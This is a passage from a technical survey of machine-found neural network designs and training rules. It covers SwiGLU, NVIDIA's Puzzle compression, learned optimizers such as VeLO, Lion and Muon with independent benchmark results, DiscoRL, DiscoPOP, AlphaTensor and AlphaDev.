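The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is either fixed or learned during training. With β = 1, Swish turns 3 into 2.86 and −3 into −0.14, so it resembles ReLU with a smooth bend instead of a corner. Ramachandran and colleagues found that Swish consistently beat ReLU, even in networks that people had tuned for ReLU. But of the search's top eight functions, only Swish and one other consistently beat ReLU across several tasks, according to *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023).

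Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had already designed Swish with β = 1 by hand for reinforcement learning, as *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out. They called it the sigmoid-weighted linear unit, or SiLU, and engineers now use both names.

Swish reached today's language models as part of a larger component called SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took an older human invention, the gated linear unit, and put several versions of it into the transformer's feed-forward part. The SwiGLU version computes

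output = (Swish(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂) W₃

where x is the token's list of numbers, the W's are matrices of weights, and ⊗ multiplies two lists item by item. The first list acts as a gate on the second. Where the gate is close to zero, almost nothing gets through.

Narang and colleagues tested the gate and the activation function both separately and together, which makes it possible to estimate how much each contributes.

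| Feed-forward part | Final loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.838 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.798 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.803 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Swish alone did slightly worse than ReLU. A gate with no activation function achieved about four-fifths of SwiGLU's improvement. GELU, a human-designed smooth function, did almost as well as Swish. The search drew attention to a good function, but most of SwiGLU's benefit comes from the gate.

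SwiGLU is nonetheless very common. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the most widely used gated variant in recent language models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use it, and Google's Gemma uses the GELU version. Nobody has a good explanation for why the gate helps. Shazeer attributed the benefit to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons poorly understood.

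### Fitting a trained model to a chip

Running a language model for many users is expensive, and memory is often the limit. A chip has to hold the model's weights and a cache of the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which avoids recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, so a design that trains well may still be inefficient to run.

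Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA developed *Puzzle*, a form of architecture search that takes a trained model, called the parent, and looks for a version of each layer that takes less compute to run. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers.

The engineers first listed six options for the attention part of each layer, including the original, versions with fewer keys and values, a single matrix, and nothing. They also listed nine options for the feed-forward part, most of them narrower than the original. That makes 54 combinations per layer and, across 80 layers, 54⁸⁰ (about 10¹³⁸) possible models.

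Puzzle trains each replacement part to imitate the original part's output on the same input, and never trains a whole candidate during the search. It trains attention and feed-forward parts separately, so each layer needs at most 6 + 9 = 15 short training runs instead of 6 × 9 = 54.

Every alternative then gets a cost and a quality score. Puzzle measures the running time and memory on the actual chip, because the number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to speed. For the quality score, it swaps one alternative into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures how far the predictions for the next token move:

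damage = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the parent model gives to a possible next token, q is the altered model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree completely. Puzzle averages it over many pieces of text to measure the damage from each replacement, then adds up these averages to estimate the damage to a whole new model.

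The last step of the search is to choose one alternative per layer. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the new model uses alternative *j* in layer *i*, and 0 if it does not. With damage dᵢⱼ, memory mᵢⱼ and a memory limit M, the problem is:

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ M, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every layer *i*

This is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Puzzle adds constraints on speed, and standard software finds a good solution within seconds.

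Suppose a model has three 4 GB layers, and the chip has room for 6 GB. Each layer can stay as it is, shrink to 2 GB, or be removed. The table shows how much each choice harms the model.

| Layer | Keep (4 GB) | Shrink (2 GB) | Remove (0 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The best of the 27 combinations keeps layer 1, removes layer 2 and shrinks layer 3. It uses 6 GB and does 7 units of damage. Shrinking all three layers also uses exactly 6 GB but does 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 units of damage. The best combination does less damage because layer 2 contributes so little that its memory is better used for layer 1.

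The chosen parts have never been used together, so the whole new model gets a final round of training, again to imitate the parent. For Nemotron-51B, which Bercovich and colleagues made from Llama, this took 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion to train the parent. Nemotron-51B kept 98.4 percent of the parent's average benchmark accuracy and produced up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each GPU.

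Random choices did much worse here than in the earlier searches for image classifiers, where they came close to the best methods. Bercovich and colleagues assembled a model at random from the same trained parts, with the same speed requirement, and trained it on 10 billion tokens. It scored 66.0 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Nemotron-51B scored 79.7 percent after the same amount of training. The comparison somewhat favors Puzzle, since a proper random search would try many models and keep the best. But a simpler method that went through the layers one at a time also did badly, scoring 70.7 percent against Puzzle's 78.4 before the final training. Many alternatives in this search space make the model much worse, so choosing well matters more than it did among the carefully selected parts of the DARTS space.

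### Newer Puzzle models

The quality score is a proxy and can miss some kinds of damage. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) applies Puzzle to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. One way to save memory is to restrict an attention layer to the most recent 8,192 tokens. The usual score barely reflects the harm this does, because the next token rarely depends on text so far back, so the paper instead scores these layers by accuracy on a test of reasoning over long documents.

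Puzzle restricted 8 of the model's 18 full-attention layers in this way. It also removed a quarter of the experts, small feed-forward networks of which each token uses only a few. On eight GPUs, the new model produced tokens 1.63 times as fast as its parent with long texts and 1.22 times as fast with short ones. After further training, its average accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the parent's. Tokens per second can overstate the benefit if a model writes longer answers. After adjusting for answer length, the new model completed requests at most 1.29 times as fast.

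Another weakness is that the damage from separate changes doesn't simply add up. In the toy example, removing layer 2 might make layer 3 more important, and shrinking layer 3 would then do more than 4 units of damage. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (July 2026) dealt with this in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* by compressing a model in three rounds. After each round, they trained the smaller model to recover before the next round of scoring. This raised the average benchmark score by 0.57 points compared with compressing the model in one round, a modest gain for the extra work.

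The parent model was Nemotron-3-Super, which combines a few attention layers with experts and Mamba layers. Mamba layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing cache. The table compares the parent with the new model and with Nemotron-3-Nano, a smaller model from the same family. The speeds are for eight GPUs that give each user 100 tokens per second, with short inputs and long answers.

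| Model | Parameters: total / used per token | Average accuracy | Tokens per second | Requests completed, relative to Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120.7 / 12.8 billion | 71.93% | 20,939 | 1.00 |
| Puzzle-75B-A9B | 75.3 / 9.3 billion | 70.74% | 42,601 | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 / 3.5 billion | 60.55% | 122,308 | 3.87 |

The new model ran twice as fast as its parent and lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The speedup ranged from 1.6 times with long inputs and short answers to 2.14 times under a stricter speed requirement. On a single H100 GPU, the new model could handle eight requests of a million tokens each at once, while the parent could handle only one. The loss of accuracy was larger on some benchmarks. Scores fell from 72.8 to 68.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses, and from 59.5 to 56.9 on a software-engineering benchmark.

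Puzzle cut some layers more than others. The parent uses 22 experts per token in every expert layer, while the new model uses between 4 and 18 depending on the layer. The engineers made some choices themselves, such as shrinking all the Mamba layers by the same amount because the software that runs the model could not handle layers of different sizes.

Puzzle mostly shrinks, restricts or removes parts that the parent already has. Jet-Nemotron (2025), another NVIDIA model, has a new attention part called JetBlock. JetBlock combines linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, with small filters that change with the input (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, *LLMForge*, 2026).

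Jiang and colleagues built a system that searches for small models suited to a particular chip. They trained a predictor on more than 2,000 architectures so that the search could estimate a candidate's loss without training it. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.75, which is high enough to guide a search, but the top candidates must still be trained to identify the best one. The search chose clearly different designs for different chips. For simulated chips that spend much of their time reading the cache, it chose fewer keys and values and wider feed-forward parts. In a separate search that trained every candidate, one model of about 300 million parameters used 40 percent less energy per token than the baseline, according to a simulation of the chip.

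### Language models that propose architectures

Language models can also suggest the designs themselves. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 to design small image classifiers that were both accurate and fast. Given a plain description of the task, the model kept proposing similar, familiar networks. Asking for a range of speeds and showing it earlier results helped, but left large gaps. Zhu and colleagues then divided the search space into six regions by the number of large filters in a network, and had the model search each region separately while keeping notes on what had worked.

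With this help, GPT-4.1 found a network for a small GPU with 94.37 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a running time of 4.35 milliseconds. An older search method had found one with the same figures. The new search took minutes instead of days, mainly because it trained no candidate networks and instead used a statistical model to predict accuracy and a table to look up running times. Other researchers had already trained and measured all 15,625 networks in the search space, so the experiment tested whether GPT-4.1 could find good designs in a known list.

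Agents that edit training code can go beyond such a list, but they also tend to use familiar ideas. The smallest models in Chen and colleagues' contest reused layers, and Narang and colleagues had already tested a version of that idea in 2021. Sharing one set of weights among all the layers cut their transformer from 223 million parameters to 65 million, but raised its loss from 1.838 to 2.164. That tradeoff made sense for agents whose goal was a small model. The agents' starting model was about a thousandth the size of the larger Nemotron-H model, so the contest is weak evidence about which designs would help at that size.

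## Optimizers and learning rules found by machine

A better optimizer would speed up the training of almost any network, so a search that found one could save many times the compute it used. But as with architectures, a rule that works on small networks may not help large ones. A new rule also has to beat Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba designed by hand in 2014.

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, which works badly when some gradients are a thousand times larger than others. Adam gets around the problem by keeping two running averages for every weight:

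m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η × m / √v

Here w is the weight, g is its latest gradient and η is the learning rate. The momentum, m, is an average of recent gradients, and √v is roughly their typical size. The full version also corrects for both averages starting at zero. If one weight's gradient is always 2 and another's is always 0.002, m / √v settles at 1 for both, so each weight moves by η at each step. If a gradient keeps flipping between 2 and −2, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. AdamW, the version that most language models use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

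Researchers have tried to replace Adam with two kinds of machine-made rule. One is a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. The other is a short formula, found by search, that engineers can read and copy into their own code.

### Neural networks as optimizers

In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM as the optimizer and applied it to each weight separately (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*). The same LSTM can therefore train networks of different sizes.

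Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest attempt of this kind. It uses a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, to compute each weight's next change. Anything bigger would be too slow to run for millions of weights. A larger LSTM, with one copy for each block of weights, sets the weights of these tiny networks. The LSTM's inputs include running averages of the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of the training run completed.

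VeLO's weights, θ, came from two nested training loops. In the inner loop, VeLO trained another network from start to finish. The outer loop then adjusted θ to lower that network's final loss, L(θ).

Calculus can in principle trace the final loss back through thousands of inner steps to θ, but the result is often wildly unstable. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead, which estimate the gradient from random trials:

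∇L(θ) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ δₖ × [L(θ + δₖ) − L(θ − δₖ)] / (2σ²)

Each δₖ is a random change to θ with standard deviation σ, and K is the number of these changes. Suppose the final loss is 2.1 after adding δₖ to θ and 2.3 after subtracting it. The bracket is −0.2, so gradient descent moves θ in the direction of δₖ.

Every term required complete training runs, so the outer loop needed a lot of compute. Metz and colleagues generated a huge variety of small tasks by randomly picking a network type, dataset, loss and size, choosing quick tasks more often than slow ones. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs around the world, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

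On 83 small test tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip, VeLO beat every standard optimizer that had only its learning rate tuned. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on more than 85 percent of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task and VeLO ran only once. VeLO also learned techniques that people use, such as taking small steps at the start and end of training, though nobody had programmed them in.

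These advantages disappeared on larger networks. VeLO fell behind well-tuned baselines above about 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks had been even a twentieth of that size. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer, Adafactor, even though VeLO used four times as much data per step. VeLO also did poorly on some long runs. On a chemistry task, it did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000, but its results got worse with 200,000 steps or more. It did poorly at reinforcement learning too, and in one test a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

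Rezk and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh then tested VeLO on four tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. VeLO was supposed to need no tuning, but its user must specify the number of training steps in advance, and the results depended heavily on that number. When given 75 percent of the real step limit, VeLO reached the target for training loss on an ad-click task but missed it on a molecule task. When given the full limit, these results were reversed. Adam with default settings ended with a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four tasks, though VeLO had the best loss on held-out images from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

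Metz and colleagues had reported almost the opposite on an early version of the same benchmark, where VeLO matched or beat a tuned Adam on five of six tasks. The exception was the molecule task, the one where Rezk and colleagues found VeLO's training loss better than Adam's. VeLO's results evidently depend heavily on the setup, which is a serious weakness in an optimizer meant to work anywhere without adjustment.

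### Lion, a formula from an evolutionary search

The optimizer search that Drexler cited, by Bello, Zoph and colleagues, built formulas from a fixed list of ingredients, such as the gradient and the momentum. According to *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the search could not change how the momentum is calculated, and its formulas did not reach the state of the art. In AutoML-Zero (2020), Real and colleagues removed most such restrictions and tried to evolve every part of a learning program, but only on toy tasks.

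Chen and colleagues, also at Google, gave their search nearly as much freedom but used it only on the optimizer. Each candidate was a program that received the weights, gradients and learning rate, along with two variables for storing history. It could apply any sequence of mathematical functions to them, chosen from a set of 45.

Very few such programs are any good. The best of 2 million random ones was clearly worse than AdamW, even on a test that needed little compute. The evolutionary search therefore started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, it picked two programs at random and copied the better one. It then added, deleted or altered a line in the copy and removed the oldest program from the population.

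Before running a new program, the system checked it for errors and for mathematical equivalence to an earlier one. By the end of a search, about 89 percent of new programs were duplicates, and skipping them cut the computation needed roughly tenfold. Each experiment still ran 20,000 to 30,000 programs. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days, around a fortieth of VeLO's TPU time, though the two may have used different chips.

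The proxy was a small training task that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many searches, scores on the proxy kept rising while results on larger tasks got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the proxy, and then tested those that still beat the baseline on a task a hundred times larger than the proxy.

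The program they picked contained a good deal of clutter, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Its core was the expression m / √(m × m), a roundabout way to compute the sign of m, which is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Chen and colleagues removed the parts that made no difference, merged two history variables into one, and named the result Lion, for "evolved sign momentum":

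u = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 g

w ← w − η × (u + λw)

The number λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The table shows one step for two weights, with η = 0.01 and no weight decay. The Adam calculation uses assumed values of √v, 0.8 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gradient, g | 2 | −0.05 |
| Momentum, m | 0.4 | 0.01 |
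| 0.9 m + 0.1 g | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| New weight with Lion | 0.49 | −0.31 |
| New momentum with Lion | 0.416 | 0.0094 |
| New weight with Adam | 0.493 | −0.301 |
| New weight with gradient descent | 0.48 | −0.2995 |

The second weight's latest gradient points the opposite way from its earlier ones and nearly cancels them out, so Adam moves this weight by only 0.001, while Lion moves it by the full 0.01. Lion's steps are usually larger overall, so it needs a smaller learning rate. Lion also stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two. Chen and colleagues needed 16 chips to train one image classifier with AdamW and 8 with Lion.

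In tests by its developers, Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute for pre-training others by up to a factor of five. The gains for language models were smaller. On the largest dataset, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion and Adafactor predicted text equally well, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on benchmarks. Google used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. People had already designed a similar optimizer, signSGD, which also uses only signs but handles momentum differently.

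### Muon and Shampoo

Adam and Lion treat each weight separately, but most of a network's weights belong to matrices. Shampoo, a human-designed optimizer from 2018, tracks how a matrix's gradients vary together across its rows and across its columns, then multiplies the gradient by matrices computed from those statistics.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is simpler. It takes the momentum for a whole matrix of weights, M, and computes

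O = M (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

Suppose the rows of M are (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and (1, −1) by a factor of 1. Lion would replace all four entries with 1, giving a matrix that stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and maps (1, −1) to zero. Muon's O has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and stretches both directions by a factor of 1, so the weaker pattern in the gradients gets as large a step as the stronger one.

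Computing O exactly is slow, so engineers start with a scaled copy of M, called X, and repeat an approximation that uses only matrix multiplication:

X ← aX + X (b XᵀX + c (XᵀX)²)

The constants a, b and c are fixed in advance, and five repetitions are usually enough. The version in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) then multiplies the result by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. This keeps the typical change to a single weight at about 0.2η for a matrix of any shape.

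### Independent tests

New optimizers often look better than they are because researchers tune them more carefully than the baseline. AlgoPerf, a benchmark designed to prevent this, fixes the network, data and hardware and measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a target. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries. A version of Shampoo won the category that allowed five tuning trials per task, and was about 28 percent faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, won the category without tuning and was about 8 percent faster than the baseline. People designed both winners, and nobody entered Lion or VeLO.

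Lion did appear in the next round, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. Each of the 13 entries had to use one group of settings for nine tasks, ranging from translation to medical imaging. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again and reached the target on six tasks. The second-place optimizer was almost identical to a well-tuned AdamW because an unsuitable setting kept its main new feature from ever switching on. Two versions of Muon came 6th and 10th. Lion came 11th and reached the target on four tasks.

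Requiring one configuration for all tasks puts optimizers that need different settings for different tasks at a disadvantage. In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW. With the best configuration for each task, Muon reached the targets in about half the time budget on average and was clearly faster than NAdamW, but it was slightly slower when each optimizer used one configuration for all the tasks. They did not run this experiment on Lion, so its low rank may partly reflect poor settings.

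Two studies of language models tuned every optimizer much more thoroughly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) first showed how weak the usual baseline was. Many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. For a model with about 100 million parameters, a better learning rate made AdamW twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimizers.

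Lion was at most 5 percent slower than a well-tuned AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its relative speed fell as models grew. Muon and SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98 percent and AdamW's was 67.15 percent.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and found that Lion's results depended strongly on batch size, the amount of text processed per step. Lion did poorly with small batches, as one might expect, because random noise easily flips the sign of a small number. With large batches, it could beat AdamW on models of 124 million parameters, but at 720 million it did worse than AdamW even with large batches. AdEMAMix and MARS,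 two human-designed relatives of Adam, performed best at that size.

Lion is a reasonable optimizer that saves memory, but careful tests do not support the large speedups reported in the original paper, at least for language models. Neither comparison included VeLO.

The evidence for Muon has become stronger. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. AdamW's results got worse with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, while Muon's and SOAP's held up.

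Some of the largest open models are now trained with Muon. Moonshot used a variant of it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek used it for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4 still uses AdamW for some parts, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026). The leading American labs mostly keep their optimizers secret, but in published recipes for large language models the main choice is between AdamW and Muon, both designed by humans.

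### Rules for reinforcement learning

Machine-found rules have done better in reinforcement learning. Learning is harder there because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the rule must also work out which actions led to the reward. In most human-designed rules, the agent learns to predict its future reward and uses the prediction to judge its actions.

Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a machine to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. They found the rule using only toy environments, but agents trained with it played Atari video games reasonably well.

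*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) then scaled up this idea. Its system, DiscoRL, has two loops, like VeLO. In the inner loop, many agents play many games. Each agent is a network that outputs probabilities for its possible actions and a list of extra predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the learning rule, takes a stretch of play and its rewards as input and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The outer loop changes the second network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

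A readable formula would be easier to study, but searching for one would be slow. The search for Lion tested roughly 30,000 programs in a single run, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out that every test in reinforcement learning requires simulating an environment. Still, Oh and colleagues could partly interpret the predictions that emerged from their rule. Some reflected large rewards coming soon, or how uncertain the agent's later choices would be.

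The first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, higher than any human-designed rule. A score of 0 represents random play and 1 represents a human tester, and the score averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games do not dominate. Other games are a fairer test because Disco57 was developed on these same 57. It also worked well on several benchmarks that were not used to develop it, including Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Disco103, developed on a wider range of environments, did better still. These results are stronger evidence of generality than VeLO's, but they come from DiscoRL's own developers and only from games.

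### Rules proposed by language models

Language models can also write candidate rules as code. An early example is DiscoPOP, from *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Holt and colleagues, 2024). It is a loss for preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers where people liked one better. GPT-4 proposed losses, the researchers trained a model with each one, and GPT-4 saw the scores before proposing more. The winner was

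loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s × e^(−βρ), where s = sigmoid(ρ)

Here ρ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, and β is a constant of 0.05. The first part is the loss from direct preference optimization, a popular human-designed method, and the second is an exponential. Both parts fall steadily as ρ increases, but their blend rises when ρ is between about −2.4 and 1.4. In that range, training can push the model slightly towards the answer that people liked less, which a human designer would probably have avoided. Lu and colleagues nevertheless reported that DiscoPOP did as well as or better than existing losses on tasks outside the search.

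Using language models to search for optimizers has had mixed results in 2026. *CliffSearch* (2026) used agents to evolve new rules for a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. In one setup, none of the valid new rules beat Adam, the starting point. *OPTScientist* (2026) restricts candidates to combinations of standard components, such as a direction and a scaling rule, though its agents can add new components when progress stalls. It produced RS-MR, a matrix optimizer that uses less memory and beat strong baselines in its developers' tests. No independent test seems to have appeared yet, and Lion also looked excellent before it was tested independently. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that any optimizer found on small tasks needs especially careful checks at other sizes.

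An agent can also be useful without inventing anything. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) put a language model in charge of improving a recommender that had used the same optimizer for years because tuning it took substantial resources. The agent replaced Adagrad (2011) with RMSprop (2012) and found good settings for it. The change improved the system's results with real users.

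## Reinforcement learning applied to algorithms and chip layouts

Reinforcement learning can also run the search, as it did in 2016 for the controller that wrote network designs. DeepMind's AlphaZero program used it to master Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a tree search looked ahead from them. In 2022 and 2023, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to two single-player games in which each completed game is an algorithm and faster algorithms score higher.

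### Matrix multiplication as a puzzle

The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, computes each entry of the result as a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, so the four entries need eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. The table shows the steps of his method when A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

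| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| m₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the result:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19

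c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ = 22

c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ = 43

c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

This method isn't worthwhile for single numbers, since it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. But the entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, which take far longer to multiply than to add, and the same method can be used to multiply those blocks. Two levels of it multiply 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, ten levels reduce the count from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

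Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, searched for more methods like this with a system called AlphaTensor. They used a representation that mathematicians already had. Number the four entries of each matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, and imagine a cube of 4×4×4 cells. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in the result's entry cₖ, and 0 otherwise. The cube is a three-dimensional tensor, T, with eight 1s. A multiplication method is a way of writing it as a sum of R simple cubes:

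T = Σᵣ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ wᵣ

Each term comes from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and its cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. The list u defines a sum of A's entries, v defines a sum of B's entries, and w gives the result entries that receive the product of the two sums. Each term therefore takes one multiplication, so the number of terms, R, is also the number of multiplications.

The usual method has eight terms, one for each 1 in the cube. In Strassen's m₁, all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1). This term puts a 1 in eight cells, only two of which should contain a 1. Strassen's other six terms cancel the six errors and fill in the rest of the cube.

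AlphaTensor starts each game with the full cube and subtracts one term per move, losing a point each time. The game ends when every cell is zero. If the program runs out of moves first, it gets a further penalty based on how much is left. Any game that reaches zero gives a correct method, so nobody has to test it.

The problem is difficult because there are more than a trillion possible moves in most interesting cases, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. Splitting a given cube into few terms is very hard, so Fawzi and colleagues helped the program by making 5 million cubes with known solutions, which only required adding up random terms. AlphaTensor trained on these as well as on its own games.

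AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in the two-element field, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting. The method relies on two copies of an unwanted product cancelling out, which doesn't happen in ordinary arithmetic, so it is useless for training neural networks. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor matched Strassen's 49 at this size, and a later system, AlphaEvolve, reached 48 with a method that uses complex numbers. AlphaTensor did improve on earlier methods for ordinary arithmetic at other sizes, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

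AlphaTensor also solved small cases of multiplying a list of numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. Fawzi and colleagues spotted a pattern in its solutions, extended it to every size and proved that the resulting algorithm works. It takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications for an n × n matrix, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

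Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a shorter running time, so in another experiment Fawzi and colleagues added the measured time on a chip to the score. AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows and columns by cutting each into 16 blocks. The methods it found were faster than both the standard routine and Strassen's method on an NVIDIA V100 GPU and a Google TPU v2. Google DeepMind (2022) reported a gain of 10 to 20 percent over commonly used algorithms for large matrices. With 49 block multiplications instead of 64, the gain could be at most 31 percent, even if additions took no time. The methods performed less well on the chip they were not designed for. The search also did not consider numerical stability, meaning how far rounding errors grow.

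### Shorter sorting programs

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's second game, in which AlphaDev writes programs directly. It writes them in assembly code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out, such as copying a number or comparing two. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. The evaluator runs the program on test lists and rewards AlphaDev when the program puts numbers in the right places. For lists of three numbers, the evaluator can test every possible order. The reward is also higher if the program is short or, in other experiments, if it runs quickly.

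The human benchmarks for lists of fixed length were sorting networks, which compare and swap numbers in a fixed order. Unlike routines for lists of varying length, they need no branches (points where a program can take one of two paths). The table gives the number of instructions when AlphaDev was optimizing for the shortest program.

| Length of list | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 |
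| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

These discoveries can be as small as the one instruction AlphaDev saved for lists of three. At one point, the human program computes the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough. Mankowitz and colleagues checked by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. For lists of up to four, AlphaDev made a larger change. Its program sorts the first three numbers and then inserts the fourth, while the human program has a separate routine for each length.

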